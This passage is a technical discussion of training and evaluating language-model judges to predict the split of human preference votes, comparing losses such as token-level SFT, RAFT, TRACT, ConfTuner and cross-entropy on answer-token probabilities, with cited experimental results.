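Li and colleagues print six sample outputs from judges trained on such rationales. Four of them are for pairs with ten votes:

| Question | Vote fraction | Judge's number | Main reason in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
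| Write a haiku about spring | 1.0 | 1.0 | Only B has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |
| List aspects of polytopes from a text | 0.9 | 0.4 | A's numbered list is clearer |
| What is an anemone? | 0.7 | 0.9 | A wrongly describes anemones as large |
| How can I get rid of a rash? | 0.5 | 0.9 | B refers the user to a specialist |

The haiku is the only one of the four where the judge's number matches the votes, but its rationale is wrong. B's first line, "Amidst blooming flowers", has six syllables if "flowers" has two, the count used in the rationale's criticism of A.

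The rash example has the opposite problem, because the judge's reason is sensible but its number is far off. Response A lists creams and home remedies, response B is one sentence advising the user to see an allergist, and the votes split evenly. The judge's rationale describes B as "overwhelmingly better" and gives no reason anybody would choose A. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two other judges from the same starting model, and those judges gave this pair 0.75 and 0.0. The rationale for 0.0 cites A's comprehensive list of treatments as a strength. Each rationale is a fluent case for its own number, so a reader could not tell from the reasoning which number to believe.

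None of the six rationales addresses how many people would prefer each response. They use the number to measure how much better B is. For example, one describes B as "marginally better" because of a single word choice and gives 0.6. But if everybody notices B's small advantage, p* is 1.

All six also give the number before the tagged field, three of them in a heading such as "Justify Score (0.90)". The samples from judges without this training don't, which suggests that the pattern comes from Gemini's rationales. If so, the judge has little left to predict at the tagged field, because it can copy the number from a few lines earlier.

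Six selected examples are weak evidence, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained a judge to score single responses from 1 to 5, using about 100,000 examples with rationales and scores written by GPT-4, then tested it on the same data. Its typical error was 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's rationale and only had to add the score, but 0.63 when it had to write the rationale itself. This suggests that the judge had learned to infer scores from GPT-4's text much better than to assess responses, though Chiang and colleagues note that memorization of the training rationales could also explain the gap.

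To solve this, the researchers discarded GPT-4's rationales after one round of training. The trained judge wrote a new rationale for every example without seeing the correct score. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on these rationales, each paired with the correct score. The new judge's error was 0.45 whether it read the rationale from its training data or wrote its own. The same procedure would suit vote fractions if the developer deletes any mention of a number from the rationales. Otherwise, many examples would pair a rationale supporting one number, such as 0.9, with a different target, such as 0.5.

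One could test the original rationales directly by giving the teacher model false fractions. If it writes a rationale for 0.2 as readily as for 0.9 on the same pair, its rationales contain no information about why people disagree. Li and colleagues don't report such a test. In their results, the rationales lowered the Qwen judge's prediction error and slightly raised the Gemma judge's.

### What the text loss learns

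The token-level loss doesn't train the judge to write p*. The argument below is derived from the form of the loss, not from experimental results.

Take a large group of pairs that look alike to the judge and have the same p*. Their labels still vary, because the votes are random. If m annotators vote on each pair, the share of the group with the label k/m is

Pr(p̂ = k/m) = C(m, k) · p*ᵏ · (1 − p*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

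where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of m. The token losses on a label add up to −ln Q(s), where Q(s) is the probability that the judge writes the complete string s. Averaged over the group, the loss is

−Σₛ Pr(s) ln Q(s) = −Σₛ Pr(s) ln Pr(s) + KL(Pr ‖ Q).

The first term on the right depends only on the labels, so training can't change it. The second is the KL divergence from the label distribution to the judge's distribution, which is zero only if the two are equal. The best-fitting judge therefore writes each string as often as it occurs among the labels. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) states this result for any numerical target.

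For p* = 0.75 and ten votes per pair, the judge's distribution would be:

| Written number | 0.4 or less | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.0% | 5.8% | 14.6% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 18.8% | 5.6% |

Language models often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Here it produces "0.8", which is close to 0.75. If the judge instead samples from its distribution, it effectively simulates ten new votes and reports the resulting fraction, which has the same standard error as ten real votes, about 0.14.

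With one vote per pair, the only labels are "1.0" and "0.0". For a pair where p* is 0.75, the best-fitting judge gives "1.0" a probability of 75% and "0.0" a probability of 25%, so greedy decoding writes "1.0". It writes "1.0" for every pair where p* is above 0.5 and "0.0" for every pair where p* is below 0.5, so the judge predicts the majority vote even though it wasn't trained on majority labels.

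The next table shows how the likeliest string depends on the number of votes:

| Votes per pair | Likeliest string at p* = 0.6 | Likeliest string at p* = 0.75 | "1.0" is the likeliest string above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | p* = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 1.0 tied | p* = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | p* = 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | p* = 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.75 | p* = 0.95 |

The most likely string is never further than 1/m from p*. This limit is 0.1 for ten votes but 1 for a single vote, which doesn't constrain the answer. The recipe therefore needs dense labels, which is why Li and colleagues switched to a different method for single votes. They did not try the text recipe on single votes, so nobody has confirmed that it needs dense labels when training judges.

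Greedy decoding adds another small distortion because it chooses one token at a time. At p* = 0.92 with ten votes, "1.0" is the most likely label, at 43%. But the other 57% of labels all start with "0", so a judge that writes digit by digit starts with "0" and ends up with "0.9". On the swapped copy, p* is 0.08 and every common label starts with "0", so the judge writes "0.0", the most likely label. The two reports add up to 0.9 instead of 1, which looks like position bias but comes only from the way we write numbers.

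Dense labels also offer less protection when the judge can't distinguish the pairs in a group. In the earlier calibration example, half of the pairs had p* = 0.9 and half had p* = 0.5, so the best single prediction was the average, 0.7. But with ten votes per pair, 20% of the labels are "0.9", the most common value, and only 9% are "0.7", so greedy decoding writes "0.9" for the whole group. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues prove that even if a model has learned the label distribution perfectly, its most likely number can differ from the correct average by as much as half the maximum label, which is 0.5 for fractions.

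### No credit for being close

The token-level loss also ignores the size of an error. Suppose the target is 0.7 and two judges each give "0.7" a probability of 60%. The first judge puts the remaining 40% on "0.6" and the second puts it on "0.1". Both have a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, but the first judge's distribution averages 0.66 and the second's averages 0.46.

The digits are a poor guide to how close two fractions are in value, and the loss doesn't correct for this. If the model splits numbers into digits, "0.9" shares its first two tokens with "0.1" but differs from "1.0" at the first token, even though 1.0 is much closer in value.

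With unlimited data the problem would disappear, because the judge could learn the label distribution exactly. Random variation in the votes helps a little, since pairs with p* = 0.75 often have labels of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, from which the judge can learn that these strings tend to occur in similar cases. With only 5,000 pairs, though, it has to learn the order of the numbers from limited evidence, whereas a different loss could build that order in.

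### Averaging over the number strings

Part of the problem lies in how the judge's prediction is read, and it has a solution that requires no new training. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, showed that taking a model's sampled output is a poor choice when the goal is a small numerical error. For squared error, the best single number to report from a distribution is its average. Their method, known as RAIL, computes

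q = Σᵧ y · P("y" | x),

where y runs over a grid of possible numbers and P("y" | x) is the probability that the model writes that number. For a judge trained on ten votes per pair, the grid has eleven entries. If the judge also gives some probability to other text, the developer can divide q by the total probability of the eleven strings.

In the example with p* = 0.75, the average is 0.75. It is also 0.75 for the judge trained on single votes, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. That judge has therefore learned the split, but greedy decoding loses it. In theory, averaging removes the need for dense labels, and it also gives the correct 0.7 for the group of mixed pairs. However, it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

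The most relevant evidence comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had four judges assess pairs of responses without further training, and compared the likeliest judgment with the average over the judgment tokens. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also measured the squared error against the average human judgment on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with several human judgments for each pair. When judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, averaging reduced this error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the gain arises because the likeliest scores of two responses are often tied, and comparing them can produce only a win, a tie or a loss.

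In other experiments on scoring single responses, the gains from averaging varied widely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, applied averaging to Prometheus-2-7B, an existing open judge, and its mean correlation with the reference scores on four test sets rose from 0.591 to 0.607. For an untrained Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose only from 0.436 to 0.437. Chiang and colleagues found a much larger gain in one of their own trained judges, from 0.521 to 0.617.

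Written reasoning may explain some of the variation. Wang and colleagues found that judges had narrower distributions after writing a rationale. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the standard deviation of its judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. When the distribution is this narrow, the average is almost the same as the most likely judgment. When judges scored responses separately on the same benchmark, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy by 6.5 percentage points using the average score and by 1.4 points using the most likely score. Reasoning helped most of the smaller models when they had to name the better of two responses directly.

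A judge trained on rationales like Gemini's would be an extreme case, because once it has written "Justify Score (0.90)", it will put nearly all of the probability in the tagged field on 0.9. The developer would have to either sample several rationales and average over them, which gives up the advantage of a single decoding pass, or remove the numbers from the training rationales.

### Training on the average

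If the average is what the developer will use, the loss can apply to it directly. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues call this regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT. For a vote fraction p̂, their loss is

(p̂ − Σᵧ y · P("y" | x))².

Training computes the probability the judge gives each number on the grid, takes the probability-weighted average of the numbers, and adjusts the judge's parameters to bring that average closer to the target. The judge doesn't need to write anything during this process. In the earlier example, the judge with 40% on "0.6" would have a loss of 0.0016, and the judge with 40% on "0.1" would have a loss of 0.0576, 36 times as much.

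The loss also works with single votes. If p̂ is replaced by a vote of 0 or 1, the loss becomes the Brier score of the judge's average, and its expected value is lowest when the average equals p*. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues prove that the best average is attainable as long as the grid contains the smallest and largest possible targets. *RELISH* (2026) supports this in practice, since its models trained with RAFT predicted well with only a few numbers on the grid. For vote fractions, the grid could be just 0 and 1. The judge's prediction would then be the probability it gives to the string "1", so training it would be almost the same as training the judge's answer-token probability.

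RAFT's loss depends only on the average of the judge's predicted distribution, so two distributions with the same average have the same loss. A judge that gives 75% probability to "1.0" and 25% to "0.0" fits a target of 0.75 as well as one that always writes "0.75". Someone who reads the judge's text instead of computing the average may therefore see "1.0".

Chiang and colleagues extended RAFT to judges that write a rationale first. Their loss, for a rationale s and a correct score y*, is

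λ(Σᵧ y · P("y" | x, s) − y*)² − ln P(s, y* | x).

The first term is the RAFT loss after the rationale, and the second is the ordinary token-level loss on the rationale and the score. The weight λ balances them, and a value of 1 worked well. The complete method, TRACT, combines this loss with the two rounds of training described above. The table gives the average correlation with the correct scores on four test sets, for versions that all started from the same model, Mistral-7B:

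| Training loss | Source of rationales | Prediction used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | None | Written score | 0.488 |
| Token-level | GPT-4 | Written score | 0.557 |
| Token-level | The judge itself | Written score | 0.521 |
| Token-level | The judge itself | Average | 0.617 |
| RAFT | None | Average | 0.623 |
| RAFT plus token-level | GPT-4 | Average | 0.556 |
| RAFT plus token-level (TRACT) | The judge itself | Average | 0.650 |

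Reading the average accounts for most of the difference between the ordinary method and TRACT. With the judge's own rationales, it raised the correlation by 0.096, and the new loss added another 0.033. Rationales contributed relatively little, since RAFT reached 0.623 without any. GPT-4's rationales made the regression-aware judge worse than having none, so other recipes that copy a teacher's reasoning may have the same problem.

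Training can also improve the rationales. Zhang, Chen and colleagues started from a TRACT judge and used reinforcement learning to reward rationales that led the judge to an average close to the correct score. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the written score, so it treats two rationales that both lead to a correct "5" as equally good. The new reward is higher for a rationale that leads to an average of 4.99 than for one that leads to 4.70. The correlation for Mistral-7B rose from 0.632 to 0.679, compared with 0.641 for the ordinary reward.

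All of these judges learned to predict scores from 1 to 5, most of them assigned by GPT-4, rather than vote fractions. The results also rely on correlation, which doesn't measure whether the predicted fractions are the right size. Compressing every prediction into the range from 0.45 to 0.55 while keeping their relative distances wouldn't change a judge's correlation, but the judge would greatly overstate how evenly people are divided. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do report one measure that would reveal this problem, the typical error in points. It fell from 1.10 for TRACT to 0.97 for their method, which is still large on a scale that spans four points.

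### A Brier loss over number tokens

A developer may want the written number itself to be right, for example because users will see only the text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, designed a loss for this purpose. They trained models to answer a question and then state their confidence as a percentage. At the point where the percentage begins, their method takes the model's scores for the tokens 0 to 100 and converts them into probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that add up to 1. If the outcome is y (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), the loss is

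Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier score the model would receive if it sampled its percentage from these probabilities. The loss requires only the outcome, so no one has to supply a target percentage.

To apply it to a judge, we can let y be a single vote for or against B. The expected loss from writing the number i/100 is then (i/100 − p*)² + p*(1 − p*), which is lowest for the number closest to p*. The total loss is a weighted average of these expected losses, so the judge minimizes it by putting all of its probability on that number. Li, Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for confidence in an answer. At p* = 0.75, always writing 75 has an expected loss of 0.1875, and always writing 100 has one of 0.25. Writing 100 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, as the judge would learn to do under the token-level loss, has an expected loss of 0.375.

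The new loss is closely related to RAFT. An average squared error always equals the squared error of the average plus the variance, so the ConfTuner loss is the RAFT loss plus the variance of the number that the judge would write. The additional term penalizes a judge for spreading its probability over different numbers, which RAFT permits. For single votes on pairs with p* = 0.75, the three losses lead to different judges:

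| Loss | What the best-fitting judge learns | Number written by greedy decoding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 75% on 1.0 and 25% on 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| RAFT | Any distribution with an average of 0.75 | Not determined | 0.75 |
| ConfTuner | 100% on 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, and tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. This error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method needed 2,000 training examples and four minutes on four GPUs.

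One of their tests resembles judging more closely, because one model assessed another's answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to state how likely GPT-4o's answers were to be correct. Its calibration error was 0.097, against 0.164 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. However, these questions have correct answers, and Li, Wu and colleagues did not test the method on preferences. The derivation also applies to votes, because it requires only outcomes of 0 or 1, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge can learn which pairs divide people.

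The method also needs each number to be a single token. If a model splits "75" into two tokens, a developer could use the ten digits instead, an option that Li, Wu and colleagues also describe. The digits 0 to 9 then stand for the fractions 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1, so 0.75 rounds to 7/9, or about 0.78. This is precise enough for labels from ten votes, because their standard error is larger than the rounding error.

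A developer who has already trained a judge with the original recipe can start by averaging over the eleven strings, which takes almost no extra work and needs no new labels. If the application can use only the written text, the ConfTuner loss is a better choice for the next training run. The vote fraction p̂ can replace y in that loss without changing which number is best. With single votes, the token-level loss is suitable only if the developer reads the average.

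## Training the answer-token probabilities instead

The answer-token probability of B, or q for short, offers another way to predict the split. It depends only on the difference between the judge's scores for the two tokens, d = z_B − z_A:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A developer can train the judge until q itself is 0.7, instead of teaching it to write "0.7". The prompt calls for a single letter, and a program reads the two scores.

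### The same loss for one vote or many

The usual loss for this is cross-entropy. A vote for B costs the judge −ln q, and a vote for A costs it −ln(1 − q). If k of a pair's m votes went to B, the average cost is

(1/m) · [−k ln q − (m − k) ln(1 − q)] = −p̂ ln q − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy against the vote fraction. Training on the fraction is therefore the same as training on every vote separately, provided that each pair has the same total weight regardless of its number of votes. This cross-entropy also equals the KL divergence from p̂ to q plus a term that depends only on the votes, so minimizing the KL divergence gives the same judge.

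Training follows the gradient, the slope of the loss. With respect to d, the slope is −(1 − q) for a vote for B and q for a vote for A, so the average over a pair's votes is

−p̂(1 − q) + (1 − p̂)q = q − p̂.

For a pair with seven of ten votes for B, the slope is q − 0.7. If the judge has q = 0.5, the seven votes for B contribute −0.5 each and the other three +0.5 each. The average is −0.2, so the update raises d. At q = 0.7, the slope is zero.

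If only one random annotator votes on the pair, the slope is either q − 1 or q. For p* = 0.7 it still averages q − 0.7, but its variance is 0.21, ten times the variance of 0.021 when the label is the fraction from ten votes. The extra noise partly cancels over thousands of pairs, so this method can learn from few votes per pair, while the text recipe with greedy decoding needs many.

The equivalence is also useful when a fine-tuning service accepts only ordinary text examples. If annotators preferred B by seven votes to three, a developer can turn the pair into seven examples with the target "B" and three with the target "A". Standard SFT on these ten examples has the same optimum as cross-entropy against a probability of 0.7 for "B", and it also teaches the judge to give other tokens no probability.

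RAFT's squared-error loss, applied to a grid of 0 and 1, is minimized at the same q as cross-entropy, but a judge trained with it learns more slowly from confident mistakes. The slope of the loss with respect to d is 2(q − p̂)q(1 − q). If the judge has q = 0.99 and the vote fraction is 0.7, the slope is about 0.006, compared with 0.29 for cross-entropy. Untrained judges often give one answer nearly all of the probability, so the difference could matter early in training.

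Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, compared training on full distributions with training on single draws in a different task, producing random numbers from a stated distribution. They fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 models, one on the exact probability of every possible next token and the other on individual numbers drawn at random. Both versions were similarly accurate on new kinds of distribution. The version trained on random draws took 1,988 updates instead of 189, but the results were statistically indistinguishable when both versions had the same training budget.

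That is encouraging for sparse labels, but Baldelli and colleagues could draw new numbers for every prompt in each pass through the data. With only one vote per pair, a judge trains on the same vote in every pass, and a large model may eventually memorize it, which would push q towards 0 or 1.

### What majority labels teach

The prediction that minimizes cross-entropy against the majority label is the probability that the majority of the votes goes to B, not p*. For a pair with p* = 0.7, this probability is 0.78 with three votes, 0.90 with ten (if a coin toss settles ties) and almost 1 with a hundred. Paying for more votes but keeping only the majority label therefore makes the judge worse at predicting the split.

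Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyze this effect in a simplified model. Each item is a list of numerical features, and annotators vote independently. In the basic version, the probability of each answer is the logistic function above applied to a weighted sum of the features. The paper compares a logistic regression that uses all m votes per item with one that uses only majority labels.

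With enough items, the regression on all votes recovers the correct weights. The regression on majority labels gets their relative sizes right but inflates them all by a factor that grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of votes per item, so its probabilities are too extreme. It also loses information about which answer is more popular. The variance of the estimated relative weights falls in proportion to 1/m with all votes, but typically only 1/√m with majority labels, because a majority label is informative only when the outcome is in doubt. With many votes, the outcome is in doubt only for items very close to an even split.

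Majority labels can be the safer choice for picking winners when the votes don't follow the curve that the regression assumes, for example because some annotators are much less careful than others. In that case, extra votes per item eventually stop improving the relative weights in the regression on all votes, while the regression on majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. The probabilities from majority labels are still too extreme, though. Cheng and colleagues show that estimating each annotator's reliability and including it in the model restores the faster rate. In their experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, models that used all labels were better calibrated and made fewer classification errors.

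The theory assumes that all annotators apply the same weights to the same features and differ only in how noisy they are, so it doesn't cover a population in which some people like long answers and others dislike them. But the argument about calibration doesn't depend on this assumption, because a flexible judge trained on majority labels will learn the probability of each majority label whatever the reason for the disagreement.

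### Fine-tuning judges on human votes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained language-model judges this way on human data. They read the judge's scores for the possible answers, convert them into probabilities, and minimize

0.8 · KL(votes ‖ judge) + 0.2 · cross-entropy against the majority label.

The majority term is meant to make training more stable, but it also shifts the target. With two options and a majority for B, the combined loss is lowest when the judge gives B a probability of 0.8p̂ + 0.2, where p̂ is B's share of the votes. If annotators prefer B seven to three, the judge is therefore trained to predict 0.76 instead of 0.7.

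Since a few votes give only a rough estimate of the true distribution, Chen and colleagues also use adversarial training. Before each update, their method finds a distribution close to the observed votes that gives the current judge the highest loss, then trains the judge on it. The new target must be within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 of the old one, so with two options, a target of 0.7 can move anywhere between 0.52 and 0.88. The search moves this target down if the judge predicts 0.95 and up if it predicts 0.55.

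With this perturbation, a judge that exactly minimizes the worst-case KL divergence would predict 0.71 for the seven-to-three pair and 0.93 for a unanimous one, so the effect resembles label smoothing that mainly changes lopsided votes. That seems sensible, because three or five unanimous votes are weak evidence that everybody agrees. However, Chen and colleagues approximate the search for the worst case with five small steps. For unanimous votes, these steps may miss it, because the loss at first falls as the target moves away from 1.

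They tested the method on four datasets. The inference sets SNLI and MNLI have five annotators per item. SummEval contains ratings of news summaries from 1 to 5. On MT-Bench, people chose A, B or a tie. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Dataset | KL, untrained | KL, majority labels | KL, full method | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
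| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's most likely answer was also the most common human one. It hardly changed, so the judges learned to predict the splits better without getting worse at predicting the most common answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, and its KL divergence fell much more on MNLI (from 0.66 to 0.26) than on MT-Bench (from 0.82 to 0.72). Fine-tuning mattered far more than the choice of model. GPT-4o, which the researchers did not fine-tune, had a KL divergence of 1.16 on MNLI and 2.48 on MT-Bench.

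To find out which parts of the method were responsible, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version (Qwen2.5-7B) | KL on MNLI | KL on SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Without perturbation | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Without the majority term | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Without the KL term | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The KL term accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets. The majority term made almost no difference for Qwen but helped Llama somewhat more. Removing it raised Llama's KL divergence on MNLI from 0.26 to 0.33.

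The result was different on MT-Bench, the only one of the four datasets that compares chatbot responses. Without the perturbation, training on the vote distribution gave a KL divergence of 0.831, almost the same as the 0.833 from training on majority labels. This is probably because MT-Bench has too few votes, with only one guaranteed per pair. When a pair has a single vote, its vote fraction is the same as its majority label, so the two kinds of training are identical.

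Having few votes per pair also limits how well any judge can score. On a pair with p* = 0.7, a judge that reports exactly 0.7 has an expected KL divergence of 0.12 when the target is the split among five votes, but 0.61 when it is a single vote. The 0.68 on MT-Bench may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

The whole improvement on MT-Bench came from the perturbation, perhaps because it made the judge less extreme. Label smoothing or temperature scaling might have achieved the same with less computation, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare their method with either. They also describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen the loss weights and perturbation size using the test data, which would make the full method look slightly better than it is.

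The SummEval result needs some caution too. Chen and colleagues say SummEval's ratings come from experts and crowd workers. Lyu and colleagues later found that in 807 of its 1,600 records, the five crowd ratings are identical copies, and that the average crowd ratings barely correlate with the expert ones. They used only the expert ratings.

*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (2026) supports the general conclusion with graded ratings. It argues that averaging people's ratings or reducing them to yes or no is a major cause of miscalibration in subjective tasks. Models that learned the full distribution of ratings were better calibrated, predicted about as well or better, and had much less need for correction after training.

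### Correcting a judge without retraining it

Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights, which a developer may want to avoid, for example because the same model has other uses. Lyu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two kinds of alternative on 14 benchmarks of human ratings, most with three to five ratings per item. They measured error by Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no overlap.

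The simplest alternatives correct the judge's output. Temperature scaling divides all the judge's scores by one fitted number. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible and is the best of the output corrections on average. It multiplies the logarithms of the judge's probabilities by a fitted matrix, adds fitted constants, and converts the results back into probabilities. It can correct a judge that overuses one rating, but items with the same original probabilities always get the same corrected ones.

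Lyu and colleagues' own method, human-residual steering, makes the correction earlier. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. At one layer, the method replaces the hidden state h with

h + αVa(x).

V usually contains eight directions, which are the same for every item. A small linear model uses the hidden state and the judge's original scores to compute the vector a(x), which has one coefficient for each direction. The number α sets the overall strength of the edit. The remaining layers then turn the edited state into answer probabilities. Training adjusts only V and the linear model, using the individual human ratings.

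To test whether such an edit could work, the researchers first calculated the ideal correction for each test item from that item's own ratings. This reduced the average distance for a Qwen2.5-7B judge from 0.565 to 0.179, or to 0.241 when the correction could use only eight directions. In actual use, the method has to predict the correction without seeing the ratings, and the distance was 0.352. A small edit is evidently enough to produce the right distribution, but predicting what people will say is harder.

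| Method | Average of 14 benchmarks | ChaosNLI | HelpSteer3 code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 | 0.371 | 0.641 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 | 0.608 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.576 |
| Human-residual steering | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.546 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.184 | 0.519 |

Steering did better than every output correction on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, and fine-tuning did better than steering on 13. The fine-tuning results come from a reconstruction of Chen and colleagues' method, which has no public code. The reconstruction uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, so the original method might do better or worse.

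ChaosNLI provides the most reliable of these figures, because its test items have 100 votes each. The judges trained on about 18,000 other items with only five votes each, so their results are good evidence that a judge can learn to predict splits even when each training item has too few votes to measure its own split.

HelpSteer3 is the only benchmark of the 14 that compares two responses. Each pair has three ratings on a six-point scale, so part of the large distance is noise in the test labels. In one run, the rank correlation between the judge's average rating and the human average rose from 0.168 to 0.505 with steering and 0.632 with fine-tuning. The trained judges had learned a good deal about which response people prefer, and how strongly. The higher correlation doesn't show that they could tell which pairs divide people, since an average near the middle of the scale can mean either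 indifference or strong disagreement.

Steering trained at most 115,000 parameters, about 88 times fewer than the 10.1 million for fine-tuning, but the time savings were smaller. On HelpSteer2, steering took about 69 minutes, plus two hours to calculate the corrections used as starting values for V. Fine-tuning took about 220 minutes. In a separate test, random starting values worked about as well, so the two hours may be unnecessary. Steering also makes each judgment slower because the upper layers have to run twice, whereas fine-tuning adds no time once a developer merges the LoRA matrices into the model.

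Neither method transferred well between benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues tested both on seven benchmarks with five-point scales, using a scoring rule for which lower is better. The untrained judge averaged 1.096, and fine-tuning on the same benchmark lowered this to 0.450. Fine-tuning on a different benchmark lowered it only to 0.786, while Dirichlet calibration fitted on a different benchmark reached 0.732. Much of what the fine-tuned judge learned was apparently specific to one group of annotators and one rating scale. The ranking of the methods can also change when labels are scarce, as a later section explains.

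### Scales with more than two answers

Many annotation forms have more than two options, such as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Cross-entropy extends to these directly, but like the token-level loss on written numbers, it doesn't account for how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Suppose every annotator chooses "B is slightly better", and two judges each give this answer a probability of 60%. If the first judge puts the remaining 40% on "B is much better" and the second puts it on "A is much better", they have the same cross-entropy.

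The ranked probability score solves this by comparing cumulative probabilities. For each point on the scale except the last, it takes the judge's probability that the answer is at or below that point, subtracts 1 if the actual answer was and 0 if it wasn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, which is 0.16 for the better judge in the example and 0.48 for the worse one. With two options, it is the same as the Brier score.

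Training the steering method on this score instead of cross-entropy reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance on all 11 benchmarks with ordered answers, from an average of 0.389 to 0.370. When Lyu and colleagues evaluated the same judges with the ranked probability score, the advantage was only 0.002, so the benefit seems modest.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes another solution that keeps cross-entropy. It replaces a scale of K points with K − 1 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the rating is above a certain point. The paper also considers earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This distance takes the order of the ratings into account but, according to the paper, doesn't directly constrain the average rating.

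### Choosing between text and token probabilities

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues compared their judges with one that writes the vote fraction as text, so the choice between training the answer-token probabilities and training the judge to write the fraction depends mostly on practical differences.

Training the answer-token probabilities requires, above all, access to those probabilities. Some commercial services return them, but often only for the few most likely tokens (OpenAI's returned five to Chen and colleagues). That is enough for choosing between A and B, but not always for a longer scale. If a service returns only text, a judge that writes its predicted split as a number is better than estimating the split from sampled verdicts, because an estimate from ten verdicts has a standard error of up to 0.16. Steering requires the most access, because the developer has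 to read and change the model's hidden state.

The written number is limited to the values in the training targets, such as tenths, while the token probability can take any value. Decoding compute matters less, since both kinds of judge need only one pass.

A judge trained on its answer-token probabilities can still write out its reasoning first, which Li and colleagues wanted to keep. But Wang and colleagues found that untrained judges' distributions become much narrower after an explanation. By the time the judge answers, it has usually argued for one side, and its probability reflects that argument instead of the range of human opinion.

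In theory, training can correct this. If the judge writes its explanation without seeing the votes, the explanation adds no information about them beyond what is in the pair. The prediction that minimizes cross-entropy is then p* after every explanation, including one that strongly favors B. The judge would have to learn to report 0.7 right after making a one-sided case. Chen and colleagues told their judges to answer without giving reasons, as did Lyu and colleagues, so their results don't show whether this training works. Chen and colleagues also point out that an explanation from their judge would support only one sampled verdict, not the whole distribution.

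Answer-token training is probably the better starting point for a developer who controls the model and doesn't need explanations, because it works with any number of votes per pair and needs no special decoding. If users also want reasons, the judge could give its probability first and then write the arguments for each side, so that the explanation can't affect the probability.

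## Checking whether the predictions match the votes

The usual ways of scoring a judge don't suit one that predicts splits. Vote fractions only estimate p*, so even a perfect judge will appear to make errors. The standard measure of calibration can also rank a perfect judge below an overconfident one.

### The test set

All pairs that share a prompt should be in the same set, either training or test, as should the two copies of a swapped pair. The test votes should come from annotators who labelled none of the training pairs, as in Kohli's test on 20 held-back annotators. Otherwise, a judge that has only learned one group of annotators' preferences will score well.

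Test pairs should have more votes than training pairs where the budget allows it. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated a comparison between a model that matched human ratings and a copy with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. A measure of the distance between rating distributions detected the difference with 1,000 ratings in total, most clearly when each conversation had 100 raters. Accuracy against the majority label needed 5,000 ratings to detect it.

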